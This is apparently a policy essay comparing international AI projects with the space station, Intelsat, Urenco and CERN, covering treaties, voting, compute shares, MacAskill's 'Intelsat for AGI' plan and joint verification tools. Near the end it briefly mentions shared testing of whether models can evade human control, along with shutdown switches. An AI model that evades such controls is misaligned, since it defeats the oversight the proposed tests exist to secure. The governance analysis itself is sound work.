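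If AI were already making research much faster, overall progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities does not clearly show acceleration. The best score began rising faster in 2024, but Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that it had gained about 14 points a year since then. AI could still be helping somewhat while progress stays steady, because the remaining problems may be getting harder. The steady trend looks more like the example in which the leader stayed 19% ahead than the one in the table.

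A paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers gives a reason not to rely on this continuing. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) says the paper reports tentative extrapolations from recent trends in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A model that completes long projects may still choose poor ones. But a treaty that governments began to negotiate now could easily be unfinished by then.

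Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also make it harder to stay ahead, because they trail the best closed models by only a few months. Katzke and Futerman expect advances to spread across borders in this way if progress is gradual, so that no country gets far enough ahead to dominate. But the comparison covers only released models, and a company might prefer to keep a model private if it was speeding up the company's research. A lead of a few months is also small only while progress is steady. In the table, a three-month lead produced nearly a fivefold advantage.

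Current evidence does not show that leads are compounding, but it would probably look much the same shortly before they began to. That makes it a poor basis for a promise that has to last ten years.

### Four years of talks

The station's partner governments took almost four years to agree on the terms of Russia's membership, and the treaty took three more to come into effect. They could accept the delay because no one was going to become dominant in the meantime. If the computing used in the largest AI training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it would be nearly 500 times greater after a negotiation as long as the one over Russia's membership.

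The lead among AI companies changes much faster. When Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, updated its main index on 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 was five points ahead. Brundage had already written in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that private companies' decisions were shifting the competitive balance within weeks or months. If a government chose one company for its national project, another might overtake it before a treaty was ready to sign.

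Both of those companies are American, so the lead between countries has been more stable than the lead between companies. This helps negotiators because they at least know which governments they need. It also weakens an argument for cooperation that Bostrom made in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to his book, he wanted countries to start working together early, while none of them knew who would gain most. He recognised that this was hard because few people then thought the project was important. By 2026 governments were taking AI seriously, but they also had a fair idea of who was ahead.

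Brundage objected at the time that some of Bostrom's proposals assume progress will be easy once it starts. If building advanced AI turned out to be long, gradual work, a very secretive international project would make less sense, and diplomats would have more time.

Forethought has considered a much faster process, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI passed agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties on how to handle an intelligence explosion. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work. The station's negotiators took years in the 1990s even with an earlier agreement to build on, which suggests that a month would be far too short unless governments had already written most of the text.

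Countries may also disagree about when to make a deal if they expect the balance of power to change. A country that expects its lead to grow has a reason to wait and bargain from a stronger position, while one that expects to fall further behind wants a deal now and may consider sabotage if it cannot get one. A temporary agreement, such as Forethought recommends, could start sooner because it would leave the hardest questions for later. But the members would then have to settle those questions when one of them might no longer need the others' consent.

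## What can be borrowed from the station, and do other precedents fit better?

An AI project could copy the station's rules more easily than its division of hardware. It would have no equivalent of the module that Japan built at home, but its members would still have to settle who decides, who may use the results and how to admit newcomers. The station's Partners have dealt with these problems since the 1980s, and lawyers who know the agreements well have written about what worked.

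### Three layers of agreement

The Partners put the station's lasting rules in a treaty, the IGA. Under Article 4, the space agencies carry out the IGA through memoranda, and then through more detailed implementing arrangements, each consistent with the layer above. Ferrazzani and Farand, who both worked for ESA and watched the negotiations at first hand, explain in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* why the agencies needed a treaty. The project would cost each party billions of dollars, it had no end date, and it raised some questions, such as liability and immigration, that were beyond a space agency's powers.

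An AI project could divide its rules in the same way. The treaty would settle who belonged, what they could use the model for and who would compensate outsiders for damage. Memoranda would set the security standards and each member's share of the computing power. Implementing arrangements would cover details such as which chips went to which data centre. Dividing the rules this way would be even more useful for AI than for the station, because governments could not renegotiate a treaty every time a better chip came out.

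The American government approved the IGA as an executive agreement, which did not need a Senate vote, so its negotiators had to make sure every provision fitted existing American law. An AI treaty might not be able to be approved this way. If it barred private companies from training large models outside the project, Congress would probably have to pass a new law first.

The United States first wanted a separate treaty with each partner. Its negotiators travelled from capital to capital, getting each government to accept what the previous one had changed, until the partners persuaded them in late 1987 to negotiate a single text. The memoranda stayed bilateral, and NASA has to be a party to every implementing arrangement. Ferrazzani and Farand compare the result to a wheel with NASA at the hub. Allies joining an American AI project should expect the United States to prefer dealing with them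 one at a time, and Forethought advises them to form a coalition before they approach Washington.

The IGA would be a poor model for how an AI project admits new members. It has no clause for admitting them, so the Partners had to amend it to let Russia in. They agreed to make only essential changes, but the talks took fifteen rounds between April 1994 and December 1996, and the changes became so extensive that the governments replaced the whole treaty. If the founders of an AI project hope to admit a rival later, they should write down the terms of admission at the start.

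### Who decides when partners disagree

Article 7 makes consensus only "the goal" and leaves the memoranda to specify what happens when the agencies cannot agree. In that case NASA decides, subject to the appeals that Wigbels described. But Japan can decide a design question for itself if it concerns only Japan's laboratory and the agreed programme documents do not cover it.

Russia has more independence than the other partners. Under NASA's memorandum with the Russian Space Agency, Russia integrates its whole segment, certifies the hardware it launches and runs a control centre in Moscow. But NASA confirms that the Russian elements meet the requirements for the station as a whole, and Russia must provide, on request, the test results showing that its hardware will connect properly.

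AI data centres could work under a similar rule. Canada could run its own site and test its own defences, while the project's operator would set the minimum standard and could demand the test results. The members would probably want inspectors as well.

The European negotiators proposed the phrase "genuine partnership", which appears in Article 1 of the IGA, because of their experience with Spacelab, a laboratory that ESA built to fly on the space shuttle. NASA managed that project and could impose changes on ESA, which lost control of its costs and schedule. On the station, each agency controls its own programme, but Ferrazzani and Farand acknowledge that the American lead role still lets the United States impose technical requirements on its partners, along with the cost of meeting them.

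They also write that the Partners have made decisions "without a trace of dispute". That 2014 judgment is now too generous, given the later argument over Russia's leaking module. But the joint bodies keep working even when political relations are very poor. In July 2022, Borisov told Putin that Russia would leave the station. The station's coordination board met on 29 July with all five partners represented, according to NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement*.

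In an AI project, allies would find it much harder to accept the rule that the leader decides. NASA's final say covers matters such as safety requirements and the schedule of visiting spacecraft. An American final say over a frontier model could extend to which requests it refuses and who receives its weights. The members could divide decisions by how urgent they are and how easily they can be undone. The operator could stop a dangerous training run immediately without asking anyone, but releasing the weights, which can't be undone, would need the agreement of several governments.

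### Shares that keep up with the chips

Each Partner's share of the station's use depends on what that Partner provides, and the agencies fixed the percentages in advance. Fixed percentages suited hardware that would stay in orbit for decades, but they would suit an AI project less well because it would keep replacing its chips and adding more.

Suppose Norway supplied 10% of an AI project's computing power and received 10% of the time left over for members' use. If the project's computing power then grew fivefold in a year and Norway added nothing, its chips would provide only 2% of the total. After another year of the same growth, they would provide 0.4%. With a fixed share, most of Norway's computing time would then come from chips the other members supplied. If the members recalculated shares every year, small countries would have to keep buying chips or lose almost all their access.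 A yearly recalculation with a guaranteed minimum for each member would be a reasonable compromise.

An AI project could adopt another of the station's rules on use almost unchanged. The Partners can trade their shares freely with one another, but under Article 9 they must all agree before a government or company from outside the partnership uses a laboratory. Under the same rule, a member such as Norway would need every other member's consent to sell computing time to an outsider such as Brazil. The rule would matter more for AI because a buyer could use the model against a member.

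### What a lawyer would keep

In *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS*, Aoki (2014) reviewed half a century of US space agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to determine which of the station's rules a future project should keep. She recommends keeping the layered agreements, the partners' promise not to sue one another, the rules on data and intellectual property, and the principle that each partner pays for its own tasks. She thinks a future project could change the rules on criminal jurisdiction, the separate registration of each module, and the lack of an end date.

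Her list would need changes for AI, because the members would probably need a common fund for chips and a way to compensate outsiders. Her flexibility about registration helps, though. Negotiators in the 1980s considered at least four systems, including registration by an international organisation, so the Partners' separate control of their modules was not the only legal option. An AI project would need something closer to registration by an international organisation, which the negotiators rejected, because its members could not each register a piece of the model.

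Aoki also describes a failed joint project, a 1977 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to study flights in which an American shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut station. American officials worried about giving away technology, and Aoki thinks better safeguards in the agreement might have helped a little. But she blames the failure mainly on the collapse in relations, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States ended the broader space agreement in 1982 as a sanction. She concludes that politics decides whether large projects between countries that are not allies succeed, and an AI project with China would be at least as exposed to political changes.

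### Intelsat, Urenco and CERN

Intelsat's voting system is a better model for AI than the station's. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, based on its share of expected telephone traffic, and that its share could never fall below 50.5% under the interim agreements. The United States could therefore block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so it needed at least one European vote.

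The Europeans could not use this to hold up the project forever. If the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% of the vote from its allies to approve it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, as the station's Partners do.

Governments set up Intelsat in two years, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. The United States promised to renegotiate in return for control at the start, and from 1973 the permanent agreements capped its vote at 40%. It could accept this because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. It would have less reason to make such a promise about AI if it expected its lead to grow.

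Intelsat did not include the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. The United States kept the first negotiations away from the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays there, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik. That system stayed small, so leaving the Soviet Union out did Intelsat little harm. But China is far closer to the American frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

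Urenco is a better precedent than the station for handling dangerous technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty in 1970 to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by increasing the proportion of the type that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. The governments oversee the business together and restrict who can learn the design. When Urenco built a plant in New Mexico, it supplied the centrifuges as "black boxes", so that the United States could host the plant and buy the fuel without learning how to make the machines.

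This resembles the sealed devices that some engineers want to build for model weights, and it shows that governments will host equipment whose workings they are not allowed to see. But Urenco's secrets got out in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home. The designs helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, though it still needed years to build and run the centrifuges. A country that already had enough chips could use stolen model weights almost immediately.

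CERN avoids the problem of secrecy by publishing its work. European governments founded it in 1954 to study particle physics at a single site near Geneva, and its convention rules out military work. Members pay roughly according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Open publication would suit an AI laboratory whose results everyone could safely read, but a laboratory building frontier models would have to keep its most valuable product secret. CERN also shows that a central laboratory can easily do without a country that provides nothing essential. It ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine and continued its experiments, while the station still needed Russian thrusters.

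| | Intelsat | Urenco | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Some | High | Very little |
| Who has the know-how | All members | The founding countries and approved partners | Everyone |
| Limit on the strongest member | Needed allied votes for important decisions | Needed the other founding governments | One vote per country |
| Moscow's role | Built a rival system | None in the partnership | Took part in research without being a full member |

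Urenco's technology was the most like frontier AI, and Intelsat's voting rules were the most useful to a country that wants to lead without deciding everything alone. Only the station had a former enemy as a full partner in running the project.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, which he calls Intelsat for AGI. The United States would own 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, with half of it divided equally and half according to population. Later members, including large companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

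Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would not vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The 52% gives a misleading impression of how much power the United States would have at the beginning. If unsold shares and shares owned by companies carried no votes, the American share of the votes that remained would be larger:

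| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Two-thirds without allies? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' only | 52 out of 67, or 78% | Yes |
| The founders' and those of countries in good standing | 52 out of 77, or 68% | Yes |
| All shares, with countries buying the last 23% | 52 out of 100, or 52% | No |

The allies' protection would then depend on the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Forethought includes this requirement in its summary of the plan but leaves it out of its draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States might be able to release a model's weights or replace the company in charge against the wishes of every other founder. The allies should insist that the treaty itself include the six-founder requirement.

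Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could join later. It could buy shares, receive profits and purchase advanced chips. In return, it would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Even if China bought the entire 23%, the founders would together have 67%, just enough to approve a major decision without China. China would not have a founder's share of the encrypted weights or access to the shutdown switches.

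If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would still receive part of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training frontier models, the members would exclude it from all AI-related trade.

Russia received a much better offer than the one Forethought's plan makes to China. In Article 1 of the station agreement, the governments named the United States and Russia together as the providers of the station's foundation, and Russia kept control of its own segment. Forethought's plan mostly avoids the problem of including a rival by proposing an allied project, with rewards for China if it stays out of the way and penalties if it competes. The rewards might persuade a country with no hope of catching up, but China is already close to the frontier and could well decide to keep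 racing.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more open about leaving rivals until later. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project, spend more if that went well and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase. This order would give the allies time to learn whether they can work together, but China would see a rival coalition growing in the meantime.

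### A project without either rival

The other way to avoid the problem is to leave out the United States as well. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries would otherwise have to depend on American or Chinese systems whose owners could restrict access, or fall behind by using less AI.

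The partners would share a few central laboratories, fewer than one per member country, and connect some of their data centres. Each partner could contribute money, chips, data or people, and its right to use the models would depend on what it had contributed. Abecassis and colleagues take this idea from CERN, but the station also works this way. The governments would supervise the project and its appointed leaders would run it, to avoid long negotiations over every decision.

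The memo's arguments for pooling resources are strong, but its arguments that the partners could reach the frontier are weaker. By its count, in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 14 times as much as the other G7 countries combined, which had 79,000. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027. That would help a great deal, but American companies are expanding too. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partners could bet on better methods instead of matching American spending, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

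They also note that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work for American companies. A large public project might attract some of them back, but it would have to compete with American salaries and computing power.

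Whether the partners could afford the project depends on how fast costs rise. The memo projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that this cost will grow 2.4-fold a year, reaching about $38 billion in 2030. A group of rich countries could pay that. Forethought's estimate of $1 trillion by the end of the decade is about 26 times higher, and few parliaments would agree to pay a share of that. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their own figures are unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026.

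The partnership would also depend on American chips, as the memo acknowledges. The United States could slow the project by refusing to sell them, although the Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return. A partnership that stayed somewhat behind the frontier would do little to stop the United States and China from racing, but it could still be worthwhile. It would give its members a model that neither government could switch off, and more influence when the two countries negotiated rules for AI.

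### Smaller projects that rivals could share

The United States and China might find it easier to jointly build tools for checking an agreement than to jointly build a frontier model. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as an example of adversaries working together on verification while competing over weapons. American scientists measured the force of a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. They were trying out ways to check a 1974 limit on the size of underground tests. Governments later set up a worldwide network of more than 330 facilities to detect nuclear explosions.

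An AI version might develop a device that showed whether a data centre was training a large model without revealing anything else about its work. The two countries could agree on what the device would measure and each design some of its parts, much as the station's agencies agreed on their hatches and cables. To check that nobody had hidden a spying tool inside, they could manufacture a batch together, choose some at random to install and let each side take others apart.

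The station model suits this work much better than it suits a frontier laboratory. Neither country would gain much power over the other from the device, and both would want the other to understand it, because neither would trust a device it could not inspect. Each would also need the other's cooperation, since a device that only Americans trusted would not reassure China. The main risk is that engineers studying how to monitor a rival's chips might also learn how to sabotage them. They could reduce this risk by doing the early work on older chips.

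Joint testing would be a little more sensitive. The two governments could agree on how to measure whether a model can evade human control, and then each test its own companies' models. They would have to be more careful when testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because people can learn what to look for from a good set of questions. They could keep those questions secret and compare only the results, although each would then have to trust that the other's tests were hard enough.

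A joint laboratory for safety research could work more like CERN. Its researchers could publish methods for making models more reliable, and both countries would benefit if the other adopted them. But the laboratory might struggle to stay useful if companies refused to let foreign researchers study their latest models, although some research into how models work can use older or openly published ones. The laboratory would also need to avoid attracting so many safety researchers that the companies building the most capable models had too few.

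Governments could go much further in limiting AI without a joint laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's safe AI. Verification is central to the proposal because the two governments do not trust each other. Inspectors would work at existing data centres, and neither country would have to give the other its models.

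Such an agreement would require far more of governments than the joint tools would, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They want the halt to last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk. Somebody would have to judge when that was possible, and the two countries would be more likely to accept the judgment if their scientists had designed the tests together.
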